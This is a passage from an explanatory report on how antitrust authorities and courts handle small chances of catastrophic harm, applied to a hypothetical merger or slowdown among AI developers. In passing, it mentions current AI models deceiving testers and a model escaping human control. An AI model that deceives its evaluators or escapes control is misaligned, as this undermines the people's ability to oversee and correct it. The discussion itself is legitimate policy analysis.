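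The timing of the evidence matters too. Later studies were reassuring about Avastin, but a company can fairly rely only on what it knew when it spoke. The Paris court gave Novartis credit for the studies that existed during its campaign. This is reasonable, but a campaign that lasted more than five years would have had to change as new studies appeared. The American doctors who boycotted chiropractors lost partly because they had kept the same position as the evidence changed.

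The four developers will have to describe the danger of larger models to customers, regulators and eventually a tribunal. They can use uncertain evidence if they present it as uncertain. Their position is strongest when they discuss their own models, as Roche's was with Avastin. If they jointly warn the public about a fifth company's models, their position will be closer to Novartis's, and an authority will want to see their internal estimates of the risk as well as their public ones.

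## How do competition authorities weigh a small chance of a large harm?

Large mergers usually need approval before they happen, so the authorities reviewing them must rely on forecasts. They can rarely be sure what the firms would have done if they had stayed separate. Economists and lawyers have therefore argued for decades about how to treat a harm that is unlikely but would be very large. Their debate is about prices and innovation, but much of the reasoning also applies to catastrophes.

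### Two decision rules

Suppose a merger has a 30 percent chance of costing consumers $10 billion and a 70 percent chance of saving them $1 billion. Under a more-likely-than-not rule, the authority acts only if the probability of harm is above 50 percent, so it clears this merger.

Under an expected-value rule, the authority multiplies each outcome by its probability and acts if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. The expected harm is $3 billion and the expected benefit is $0.7 billion, so the authority blocks the merger.

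The expected-value rule can also be the more lenient of the two. If a merger has a 60 percent chance of costing consumers $1 billion and a 40 percent chance of saving them $10 billion, an authority that asks only whether harm is likely will block it, and consumers will miss an expected gain of $3.4 billion.

An authority that follows the expected-value rule blocks a merger when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, where H is the harm, B is the benefit and p is the probability of harm. This means it blocks the merger when p is greater than B / (H + B). If the harm and the benefit are equal, this threshold is 50 percent and the two rules agree. In the first example it is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If the harm is a catastrophe a million times as large as the benefit, the threshold is about one in a million. Almost any suspicion of danger would then be enough to block a merger, unless the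 merger might also prevent the catastrophe.

The more-likely-than-not rule works well in a lawsuit over a $1,000 debt, because a mistake costs either side the same $1,000. In merger cases, wrongly blocking a deal and wrongly allowing it often do unequal harm. Shelanski and Katz (2005), in *Merger Analysis and the Treatment of Uncertainty*, pointed out that American agencies and courts had not taken full advantage of well-developed tools for making decisions under uncertainty. Katz and Shelanski (2006), in *Mergers and Innovation*, examined mergers that affect new technology, where forecasts are especially hard. Some people wanted authorities to intervene less in such mergers for fear of damaging innovation, while others wanted them to analyse innovation just as they analyse prices. The *Antitrust Law Journal* published both papers in 2007.

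Frederick Beckner and Steven Salop applied decision theory to antitrust in 1999. In their account, a judge starts with a belief, based on past experience, about how often a certain kind of conduct is harmful. The judge then gathers more evidence only if it is likely to improve the decision enough to justify its cost, and finally chooses the outcome with the lowest expected cost of error. Salop returned to the subject in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (2017), which discusses presumptions and burdens of proof. The decision-theory method is hard to start for a danger such as an AI catastrophe, because the judge has no past examples from which to form the initial belief.

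The official procedures still look different. Kaplow (2024) argues that basic prescriptions of decision analysis conflict with the protocols that authorities use for mergers.

### The British proposal

In 2019, a panel appointed by the UK government and led by the American economist Jason Furman proposed that British merger law take the size of the harm into account. The panel was worried about large technology companies buying small ones that might have become serious rivals. Most start-ups fail, so an authority can seldom prove that a particular one would probably have succeeded. But if a large company buys dozens, it may well remove the one that would have challenged it.

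*A question of balance* (2019), by the competition economics firm RBB, describes a proposal for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to replace its "balance of probabilities" test of whether harm is likely with a "balance of harms" test. The CMA would then consider how large the harm might be as well as how likely.

One objection is that the CMA would have to guess the numbers. In the merger with a possible $10 billion loss, it should clear the deal if the chance of harm is 5 percent and block it if the chance is 20 percent. Few people could confidently say which figure is right for a two-year-old company. A court reviewing the decision would also find it hard to call either figure unreasonable, so the CMA would gain a lot of discretion. Founders and investors worried that some start-ups might never begin if it became harder to sell to a larger company, since many raise money on the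 prospect of such a sale.

Supporters can answer that the CMA has to guess anyway. If it clears a merger because the chance of harm is only 30 percent, it has estimated the risk and then treated it as zero. This is a good reply to the complaint about guesswork, but it doesn't answer the one about discretion.

The UK government did not adopt the balance of harms. A taskforce led by the CMA took up the problem in 2020. *The SMS regime*, an appendix to the taskforce's advice, cites widely held concerns that authorities had intervened too little in digital mergers. The taskforce proposed keeping the existing legal test for the most powerful digital firms but requiring less certainty of harm. The government consulted on that idea in 2021 and dropped it in 2022. It kept a proposed duty on these firms to report their larger planned mergers, and that duty became law in 2024.

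The CMA could still block mergers under the ordinary test. According to a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, there had been only two outright bans on acquisitions by the largest technology companies: Meta's purchase of Giphy in 2022 and Microsoft's purchase of Activision in 2023. Both were British decisions, although Microsoft completed its purchase after changing the terms.

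### The cost of mistakes

Frank Easterbrook, then a Chicago law professor, used similar reasoning in 1984 to argue for less intervention. A court can wrongly condemn harmless conduct (a false positive) or wrongly allow harmful conduct (a false negative). Easterbrook thought false positives were usually worse because market forces don't correct them. A mistaken ban on a useful practice sets a precedent that makes every firm in the country give it up. When a court mistakenly lets a monopoly survive, though, its high prices attract new competitors, who eventually bring prices down.

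Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts decision theory as a neutral tool and agrees that the strict rules of earlier decades probably discouraged some efficient conduct. But he argues that conservative writers apply it with bad assumptions. They exaggerate how often courts condemn good conduct and how much damage this does, and they play down the opposite mistake of allowing harmful conduct. The history of precedents gives some support to both sides. The Supreme Court abandoned its automatic ban on manufacturers setting minimum resale prices in 2007, which shows that courts can correct what they come to see as errors, but the correction was slow because the ban dated from 1911.

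The dispute over how much evidence plaintiffs should need continues. Andrew Gavil and Salop argue that assumptions favourable to defendants have led courts to demand too much evidence, and they would use decision theory to adjust the burdens of proof. *Against The Sliding Scale* opposes their reforms.

Easterbrook's argument is hard to apply to catastrophes, because new competitors cannot reverse mass death. If a court wrongly blocks a merger, the firms can try again later. This difference seems to favour blocking any merger of AI developers that might be dangerous. But if the merger would have ended a dangerous race, blocking it could be the irreversible mistake. Comparing the harm from each kind of error helps only if the court has some evidence about whether rivalry makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

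### The most likely outcome in Europe

The CJEU settled the standard of proof for EU mergers in *CK Telecoms* (2023). The owner of the British mobile network Three had agreed to buy its competitor O2, which would have reduced the number of network operators from four to three. The Commission blocked the purchase in 2016. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm. The CJEU held that this was too strict, and that the Commission has to show only that a significant impediment to effective competition is more likely than not.

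In an earlier judgment, from 2008, the CJEU told the Commission to decide according to the economic outcome "most likely to ensue", as quoted by ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies. In the example with a possible $10 billion loss, the most likely outcome is a saving of $1 billion. Taken literally, the CJEU's words would require the Commission to ignore the larger, less likely loss. ERT also cites the Court's principle that a complicated theory of harm does not change the standard of proof. Complexity can only make the theory less plausible, which would hurt an enforcer who has to explain step by step how a merger leads to a catastrophe.

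The European Commission (2026) published draft merger guidelines on April 30, and EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reported the adoption of the final version on December 7. The new guidelines replace those from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after January 1, 2027. They include the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions", which The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) explains as takeovers in which the buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is developing. Guidelines bind the Commission but not the courts, so the new ones cannot displace the standard in *CK Telecoms*.

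The April draft applied that standard to the overall conclusion about a merger. Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines* says that the individual facts behind the conclusion do not each have to meet it. ERT disputed that the *CK Telecoms* passage cited in the draft supports this.

Assessing each step of an argument separately can give the wrong answer, especially when the chain of reasoning is long. Suppose a merger leads to disaster only if three independent things happen, each with a probability of 60 percent. An enforcer could prove that each step is more likely than not, yet the chance of all three is only about 22 percent. Now suppose a merger could damage competition in two independent ways, each with a probability of 40 percent. The enforcer can't prove that either is more likely than not, but the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Assessing the conclusion as a whole gives the right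 answer in both cases.

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines did not explain how to combine the probability of a harm with its size. Oxera, an economics consultancy that was also preparing a study of mergers for the Commission, raised this in its response, *European Commission Draft Merger Guidelines under EUMR 139/2004* (2026). It recommended that the Commission ask whether a merger reduces "expected consumer welfare", and count uncertain harms and uncertain benefits in the same way. According to Oxera, the draft already recognised this approach for benefits but not for harms.

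Oxera's proposal would let the Commission keep the standard of proof but change what it has to prove. If the Commission were more than 50 percent sure that a merger creates a 30 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, it could treat that chance as the harm. This sensibly reconciles the two rules, but it is a consultancy's recommendation and fits poorly with the CJEU's instruction to look for the most likely outcome.

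European practice already gives the size of the harm some weight in another way, when the Commission assesses the benefits that merging firms claim. ERT cites two Commission decisions for the principle that the greater the possible harm to competition, the surer the Commission must be of those benefits. So once the Commission has shown that some harm is likely, a large possible harm can make it harder for the firms to prove their case on benefits.

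### Lower thresholds elsewhere

American merger law looks more open to small probabilities, because section 7 of the Clayton Act uses the words "may be". The Supreme Court said in 1962 that these words concern probabilities, not certainties. The Court has also described the section as meant to stop threats to competition in their "incipiency", before they do much damage. Carstensen and Lande (2019) want courts to take that idea seriously again. They would block mergers above certain size thresholds unless the firms could "clearly" show that competition would not suffer. They argue that nobody knows exactly how many competitors a market needs, so it is safer to keep some to spare.

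Recent practice has been less favorable to enforcers. In 2022 the FTC tried to stop Meta, the owner of Facebook, from buying Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app called Supernatural. The FTC argued that Meta would otherwise have entered the market with its own app, so the purchase would remove a future competitor. In January 2023, Judge Edward Davila held that the FTC had to show a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered, which he read as a likelihood noticeably greater than 50 percent. Meta had plenty of money and engineers, and its staff had discussed turning its game *Beat Saber* into a fitness product. But it had little ability to produce workouts, and the judge was not persuaded that it would have entered on its own. He refused to halt the purchase, and Meta completed it the following month.

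Davila applied this threshold to one step of the FTC's argument, whether Meta would have entered the market. A 40 percent chance of entry would have carried no weight, however much consumers stood to gain. Other judges need not follow this trial court ruling, but an enforcer with an uncertain theory of harm can expect the defence to cite it.

The UK uses two thresholds. As another paper for the OECD explains, the CMA first asks whether there is a "realistic prospect" that a merger will substantially lessen competition. If so, the merger can go to an in-depth second phase, in which an inquiry group decides the question on the balance of probabilities. A 30 percent chance of harm could easily be a realistic prospect, so the CMA could investigate the merger in the first example but could not block it. This is a reasonable compromise if more investigation will improve the forecast, but it is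 less useful if the uncertainty will remain however long the CMA investigates.

New Zealand goes further and applies a low threshold to the final decision. Its courts have held that a lessening of competition can be "likely" if there is a real and substantial risk of it, even one below 50 percent. In *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, Lazarovitch (2009) argued that the Court of Appeal's version of this test is a poor way to evaluate a merger's consequences and makes the law harder for businesses to predict.

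A low threshold differs from an expected-value rule because an authority can apply the threshold without considering the size of the harm or the benefit. The table compares the three approaches.

| Possible results for consumers | Expected result | Harm more likely than not? | Expected value | Real chance of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lose $10bn, 70% save $1bn | $2.3bn loss | Clear | Block | Block |
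| 60% lose $1bn, 40% save $10bn | $3.4bn gain | Block | Clear | Block |
| 30% lose $1bn, 70% save $10bn | $6.7bn gain | Clear | Clear | Block |
| 5% lose $100bn, 95% save $1bn | About $4bn loss | Clear | Block | Probably clear |

The last merger most resembles a catastrophe, and a lower threshold probably would not catch it. An authority that wants to prevent very unlikely disasters has to consider how large they would be.

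### Rivals that have only begun to emerge

The D.C. Circuit relaxed the standard in a different way in *Microsoft*. Netscape's web browser and the programming technology Java threatened Windows because software written for them could run on many operating systems. Neither could yet replace Windows, and nobody could show that either would have done so if Microsoft had not interfered. Microsoft argued that the government therefore had not proved that Microsoft's conduct preserved its monopoly.

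In the Microsoft case, the court asked whether excluding emerging threats can generally be expected to contribute significantly to keeping a monopoly, and whether Netscape's browser and Java were such threats when Microsoft acted against them. It answered yes to both. It did not require proof of what those rivals would have become, reasoning that Microsoft should bear some of the uncertainty because its own misconduct had made this impossible to find out. However, the court wanted clearer evidence of causation before breaking up the company, and it sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the remedy.

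In *Nascent Competitors* (2020), Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu argued for applying this approach to acquisitions. They focused on young firms whose innovations pose a serious but uncertain threat to a dominant company. If enforcers had to prove that each firm would probably have succeeded, a dominant company could buy possible challengers before their prospects became clear. Hemphill and Wu suggested that enforcers look closely at the buyer's plans and motives. The buyer often understands the market better than a court does, so if its executives describe a small firm as a threat worth removing, that is evidence that the threat is real.

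This approach is risky because executives worry about many firms that later fail. It also depends on the buyer already being dominant. When no company has a monopoly to protect, there is less reason to assume that buying a start-up will harm competition.

AI developers leave similar evidence in their internal documents. If one developer's staff describe a smaller laboratory as the only one likely to match their next model, an enforcer could cite that description to challenge the developer's plan to buy the laboratory. The documents would show a danger to competition but not to people.

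### A merger of AI developers

Suppose that two of the four developers in the coordinated slowdown plan to merge, and an enforcer objects that this would make a catastrophe more likely. American agencies were not quick to challenge AI deals in the first half of 2026. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they let several big deals in AI and related industries proceed, although they signalled interest in deals that transfer staff and licences.

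The enforcer could say that independent developers find faults in each other's models, and that the merger would leave one fewer developer to do this. It could add that more of the world's software would come to depend on a single model, so one hidden flaw could do more damage. The merging developers would reply that they could stop racing each other and spend more time on safety.

An expected-value calculation would depend almost entirely on how much a merger changes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the merger would save customers $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the merger makes the catastrophe more likely by one chance in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the enforcer should block it. If the increase is one chance in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the merger should go ahead. If the merger instead makes the catastrophe less likely by one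 chance in 10,000, blocking it has an expected cost of $12 billion. No existing test of an AI model could distinguish between these possibilities.

The enforcer might satisfy the more-likely-than-not rule by defining the harm as an increase in risk, just as the four developers could define their benefit as a reduction in risk. It would still need evidence that the net effect is an increase in risk.

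But the proposals and decisions that relax the standard all concern how sure an authority must be that *competition* will suffer. The Furman panel wanted the CMA to act on a small chance of losing an important competitor. The court in *Microsoft* accepted uncertainty about whether excluded products would have challenged Windows. Neither suggested that an authority could block a merger over some other kind of harm. An enforcer that proved a merger created a 30 percent chance of mass death would still have to explain how the merger lessened competition.

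The reasoning in *Microsoft* also applies only partly. A merger can create uncertainty about how carefully two developers would have behaved as rivals, and it is fair to hold that uncertainty against them. But nobody knows whether people can control much more capable models, and the merger did not cause that uncertainty.

Oxera used "expected consumer welfare" to explain how to assess a merger under the EU Merger Regulation, which prohibits mergers that significantly impede effective competition, so showing that a catastrophe would harm consumers isn't enough. Linklaters' *The proposed refresh of EU merger control* notes that the draft guidelines considered matters such as resilience and sustainability only "to the extent they are relevant for the competitive process". The draft defined resilience to include the ability of the EU's market to withstand serious shocks, and an AI catastrophe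 would be such a shock. The enforcer would still have to show that the merging firms compete over resilience, or that losing a competitor makes the market less able to withstand such a shock.

The more promising argument is that developers compete on safety and the merger would weaken this competition. The enforcer could look for customers who compare safety tests before choosing a model, or for emails showing that one developer added a test because its rival had. It would not have to quantify the loss precisely. ERT objected to the draft's description of non-price factors as hard to quantify, fearing that the Commission would use it to dismiss the merging firms' evidence. The enforcer's evidence is also hard to quantify, and an authority that gives weight to unquantified improvements in safety should give weight to unquantified losses too.

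If the enforcer proves that a merger would probably reduce competition on safety significantly, it may not need to prove any risk of catastrophe. The merger would be unlawful even if the worst result were a slightly less reliable office assistant. That risk could help explain why customers care about safety, but the case would rest on evidence about what customers and developers do.

This argument fails if the merger makes AI more dangerous without weakening competition. For example, a small developer might buy a company with a large supply of chips and use them to train a dangerous model sooner. Competition might even increase, since the developer could challenge the leaders. The enforcer would then have no grounds to object under merger control. In the EU, a national government could still try to intervene under Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states protect legitimate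 interests such as public security. EUbusiness reports that the new guidelines explain when they may do this for mergers that raise no competition concerns. This is a separate legal power with its own conditions, so the government could not simply apply the relaxed tests for emerging rivals.

Merging developers would face a similar limit if they claimed that their merger made a catastrophe less likely. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* says that under the draft, security and resilience benefits had to meet the usual conditions for merger efficiencies, including that they reach the customers whom the merger would otherwise harm. Quinn Emanuel's *Draft EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) warned that comparing future harms with future benefits is often highly speculative. The law firm wanted the Commission to presume benefits when firms in innovative industries combine complementary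 skills. Two AI developers could try to use such a presumption, so easier rules on speculative effects might benefit merging developers as much as enforcers.

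## How do other courts and agencies handle remote disasters?

Agencies that regulate poisons, nuclear plants and banks routinely deal with unlikely disasters, and people often sue them for doing too much or too little. Judges in those cases have had to decide how likely a danger must be before an agency may act on it. Some of their answers would help the four AI developers more than anything in competition law.

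### Lead in petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines more efficient, and by the mid-1970s about 90 percent of the country's motor fuel contained it. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts or that most of the lead in the air came from cars. But people also absorb lead from food and old paint, so researchers could not isolate the harm caused by lead from cars. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages to an average of half a gram per gallon.

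In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. Five of the nine D.C. Circuit judges rejected both arguments. Judge Skelly Wright wrote for them that danger is made up of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". A more severe harm can therefore count as a danger at a lower probability. This resembles the expected-value rule that some economists recommend for mergers, although Wright did not multiply probability by severity.

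He relied on a 1975 case about a mining company that flushed waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where several towns got their drinking water. Doctors had a theory that swallowing the fibres could cause cancer, but the evidence was inconclusive. The Eighth Circuit still held that the waste endangered health. Because the risk was fairly remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping instead of ordering it to stop at once. The EPA had likewise phased the lead out gradually. AI developers could sensibly follow the same approach and choose milder restrictions when the evidence of danger is weaker. They could defend a contract that delays the riskiest kinds of training more easily than one that stops every larger model.

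Ethyl also objected that plagues and storms are known to kill people, whereas no community had ever suffered a disaster from car exhaust. Wright answered in a footnote that a new kind of threat is not harmless just because it has no past disasters to learn from. Congress wanted the EPA to act before a disaster happened. Antitrust courts can take a different view. In the chiropractors' case, the judges held the lack of any study against the doctors who claimed a danger.

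In another footnote, which is less helpful to the developers, Wright said that the trade-off between probability and severity "must be confined to reasonable limits", and gave the example of the worst kind of nuclear reactor accident. The D.C. Circuit had earlier found the chance of such an accident so low that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention, despite its horrible consequences. So severity can't make up for a negligible probability, though Wright did not give a figure for "negligible".

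Before banning an additive under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to find that its likely replacement would be less dangerous. The relevant section expressly required no other finding. The four developers' contract fails the same test if a careless fifth developer would supply the models they hold back.

Four judges dissented. The EPA had argued in part that lead from exhaust settles in dust, small children eat the dust, and their bodies absorb the lead. It admitted that it had not established every link. Judge Wilkey said that toddlers do not play in busy streets, so he did not think it more likely than not that this lead reached them. Several other government departments had criticised the EPA's evidence. Judge MacKinnon agreed that the EPA could take precautions, but wanted "a rational, demonstrable basis in fact". Later research on children proved the EPA right about lead. But an argument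 that faster AI development leads to mass death has more links than the one about dust, and scientists have studied most of them less.

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how large a risk must be before an agency may regulate it. Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to lower the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Instead, it assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

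The Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in a case usually called *Benzene*, though no opinion had majority support. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, said that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk. In his view, a one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause fatal cancer is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well want to do something about a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will kill. He left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant.

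An industry witness had estimated that, on the most cautious assumptions, current exposure would kill at most two out of 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is about one in 2,000, much closer to Stevens's dangerous example than to his harmless one. OSHA might have won if it had adopted this figure and explained why it was significant. But it declined to rely on the estimate and said precise measurement was impossible. In 1987 it set the limit at 1 part per million after all, this time with its own numerical estimates of the risk.

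Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure posed a significant risk. A tribunal could likewise ask the developers to prove that their contract probably removes a significant risk. Stevens also said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could rely on cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even at the risk of protecting workers too much.

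The two numbers in *Benzene* are harder to apply because they describe the risk to one person. A one-in-a-billion chance of death for each of the world's eight billion people could mean about eight separate deaths, or a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies together. The expected number of deaths is the same, and *Benzene* doesn't address whether to treat the two risks differently, but many people would consider the second worse because nobody would be left to recover from it.

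### Terrorists at nuclear plants

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but it does not stop them from going ahead. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, opponents of nuclear power argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to study what a terrorist attack could do to the plants it licensed.

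The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to study a possible attack on a store for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. It said that an attack was too far removed from the licence, that nobody could calculate the risk, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis and that a public study could reveal secrets. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four reasons. The judges thought the NRC could examine likely weapons, weak points in the plant and possible releases of radiation without knowing the probability of an attack. The NRC had itself recommended using expert judgment and imagined scenarios to study rare accidents when data were scarce.

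The judges also noted that the NRC was reviewing its security against terrorists "top to bottom", which was hard to reconcile with its claim that an attack was too remote to consider. In 1988 the same court had reached the opposite conclusion about an Air Force radio network. Opponents said the network would make nuclear war more likely, but the court found the connection too weak to require a study.

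In the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing the plant's licence for twenty years. The state lost, partly because the court did not find the required "reasonably close causal relationship" between the licence and the harm. The NRC had said that the risk of an attack depended on political, social and economic factors outside its control. The court compared the case with an earlier one in which neighbours of Three Mile Island said that restarting the plant would damage their mental health. The Supreme Court had held that harm caused by fear of an accident was too remote, although it added that harm from an actual accident would be "an entirely different case".

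Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called this part of the decision troubling and said the judges had ignored the purpose of the environmental statute. The criticism seems fair, because a licence to run a plant for another twenty years keeps a target in place, even though terrorists decide whether to attack it.

The Third Circuit's second reason was stronger. The NRC admitted that it could not accurately calculate the chance of sabotage. But it had already studied severe accidents that start inside a plant, and it expected an attack to do no more damage than those. New Jersey had no evidence against this.

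The two courts disagreed about what the NRC had to study, and opponents who won such a study gained little from it. After the 2006 ruling, the NRC prepared a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to that assessment and held that the NRC did not have to share secret security information with the opponents, even in a closed hearing.

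AI companies are in the NRC's position whenever they spend heavily on a danger and then call it speculative in court. Conversely, if the four developers tell a tribunal that a catastrophe is a serious possibility, the plaintiffs will ask what each of them did about it before the contract. The NRC's comparison with internal accidents could also help the developers, because it sets an upper limit on the estimated harm without requiring a probability. For example, experts could compare an AI-assisted attack on a power grid with past blackouts. The method doesn't work for a model that escapes human control, because no accident on record is known to be at least as bad.

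A court that follows the Third Circuit on causation might also discount the danger that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, because the terrorists' own choices come between the model and the deaths.

### "Purely hypothetical" risk in Europe

European farmers used to feed small doses of antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, banned four of these drugs. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk, and Pfizer sued.

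In *Pfizer* (T-13/99), decided in September 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on antibiotic additives (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). *The Precautionary Principle*, an article on the ruling, quotes the court as saying that a precaution does not require "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" but cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before acting, the authorities must have experts assess how probable and how serious the harm would be. They may then decide for themselves how much risk society should accept, though they may not aim for zero risk. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

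The test separates dangers with some scientific support from those that are merely imagined. The danger from virginiamycin met the test because laboratory studies and some observations on farms suggested that resistance could spread, even though nobody had measured how often people fell ill. The developers could meet it for some dangers by showing that current models already deceive testers or help with dangerous biology. A predicted danger from a future model would fail if no experiment supported it, even if it would kill many people.

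*The Precautionary Principle* reads the judgment as giving the EU's institutions some discretion while stopping them from abusing precaution. People who think a public measure is too weak can also invoke the principle. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that in such challenges to regulations the EU courts have looked for a quantitative threshold of risk, an approach it considers lawful but unfaithful to the meaning of precaution. These cases all concern public authorities, whereas in *Hilti* the court that later upheld the antibiotics ban refused to let a dominant company act on its own belief that its competitors' nails were dangerous.

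### A machine that might destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider smashes particles together in a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, a European research organisation, built it with some American money and equipment. In March 2008, a few months before it was due to start, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii. They said the collisions could destroy the planet.

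They described several ways this might happen. The machine might make a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it. It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that could break up atoms. Wagner and Sancho wanted an injunction until somebody had properly reviewed the machine's safety. Their main legal argument was that the Department of Energy had not prepared the environmental study that the 1969 Act requires.

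CERN had already commissioned safety reviews. The 2008 review relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. By its estimate, these collisions had already been equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes, and they had not destroyed the planet. Most physicists also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate immediately, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s.

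Critics of the cosmic-ray argument replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot through the Earth at almost the speed of light, whereas one made in a head-on collision might move slowly enough to stay. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated that very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, would stop even the fast black holes. If these black holes were dangerous, they should already have destroyed the old white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

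In September 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe. The environmental Act covers only major federal actions, and she found that the project was not one because the United States did not control it and had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost. In August 2010, when the collider had been running at high energy for several months, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It said that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It also said that the lack of an American study had not caused the danger, and that ordering one would not remove the danger because CERN would run the collider anyway.

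Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the substance in 2010, when it rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to intervene at CERN. It held that she had to give a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, and that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. This applied however large the feared harm, because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by imagining a terrible enough result.

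The American rulings on standing would not affect the four developers, because a defendant does not need standing to raise a defence. They would be a problem for a private plaintiff who claimed that a merger of AI companies increased the chance of a catastrophe. A government enforcer would not have to show a personal injury, but it would face the same question about causation if foreign developers were going to build the dangerous model anyway.

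### How could a judge decide?

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson asked what would have happened if a court had reached the question of safety, and showed that the usual legal tools work badly. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction weighs the harm on each side and how likely it is. If the possible harm is the end of the world, it outweighs the harm of delaying an experiment at almost any probability, so the plaintiff would always win. But a judge who refused to hear any such case would also refuse one in which the danger was real.

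A judge cannot check the mathematics in the collider's safety argument. Expert witnesses do not solve this problem, because hardly anyone except particle physicists understands the physics, and many of their careers depended on the collider. Johnson suggested that the judge examine the people and institutions behind the argument. A court can ask whether the theory is still unsettled, whether the researchers may have made mistakes, whether their organisation was too ready to believe good news, and whether money or loyalty could have influenced them.

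He found reasons for concern at CERN. Physicists had changed their argument for the collider's safety over the years. At first they said that no foreseeable machine could make a black hole. When new theories suggested that the collider might, they said that any black holes would evaporate. When some people questioned that, they pointed to the survival of stars as evidence of safety. Each new argument may have been better than the last, but the changes showed that earlier confidence had been premature. The collider's safety reviewers also had close ties to CERN.

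Judges know how to assess this kind of evidence. In the chiropractors' case, Judge Getzendanner did not decide whether chiropractic worked, but she could see that the doctors' committee had closed its mind. A competition tribunal could examine the developers in the same way, by finding out who wrote their risk assessments, whether outsiders checked them, and what happened to employees who disagreed.

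Johnson's method is better at exposing weak arguments than at measuring danger. A biased organisation can be right, and most physicists would say that CERN was. A judge who distrusted the experts on both sides would still have to decide who wins, and would probably rely on the burden of proof.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg used the collider to make a more general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that figure assumes their argument is sound. The true probability has two parts:

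P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(the argument is sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(the argument is flawed).

Suppose scientists calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have made a serious mistake. Suppose also that if they have, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the risk they calculated. Scientists make serious mistakes more often than once in a billion papers, so a single argument can rarely justify such a low figure.

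An estimate may be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, in the model built on it, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They were wrong, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

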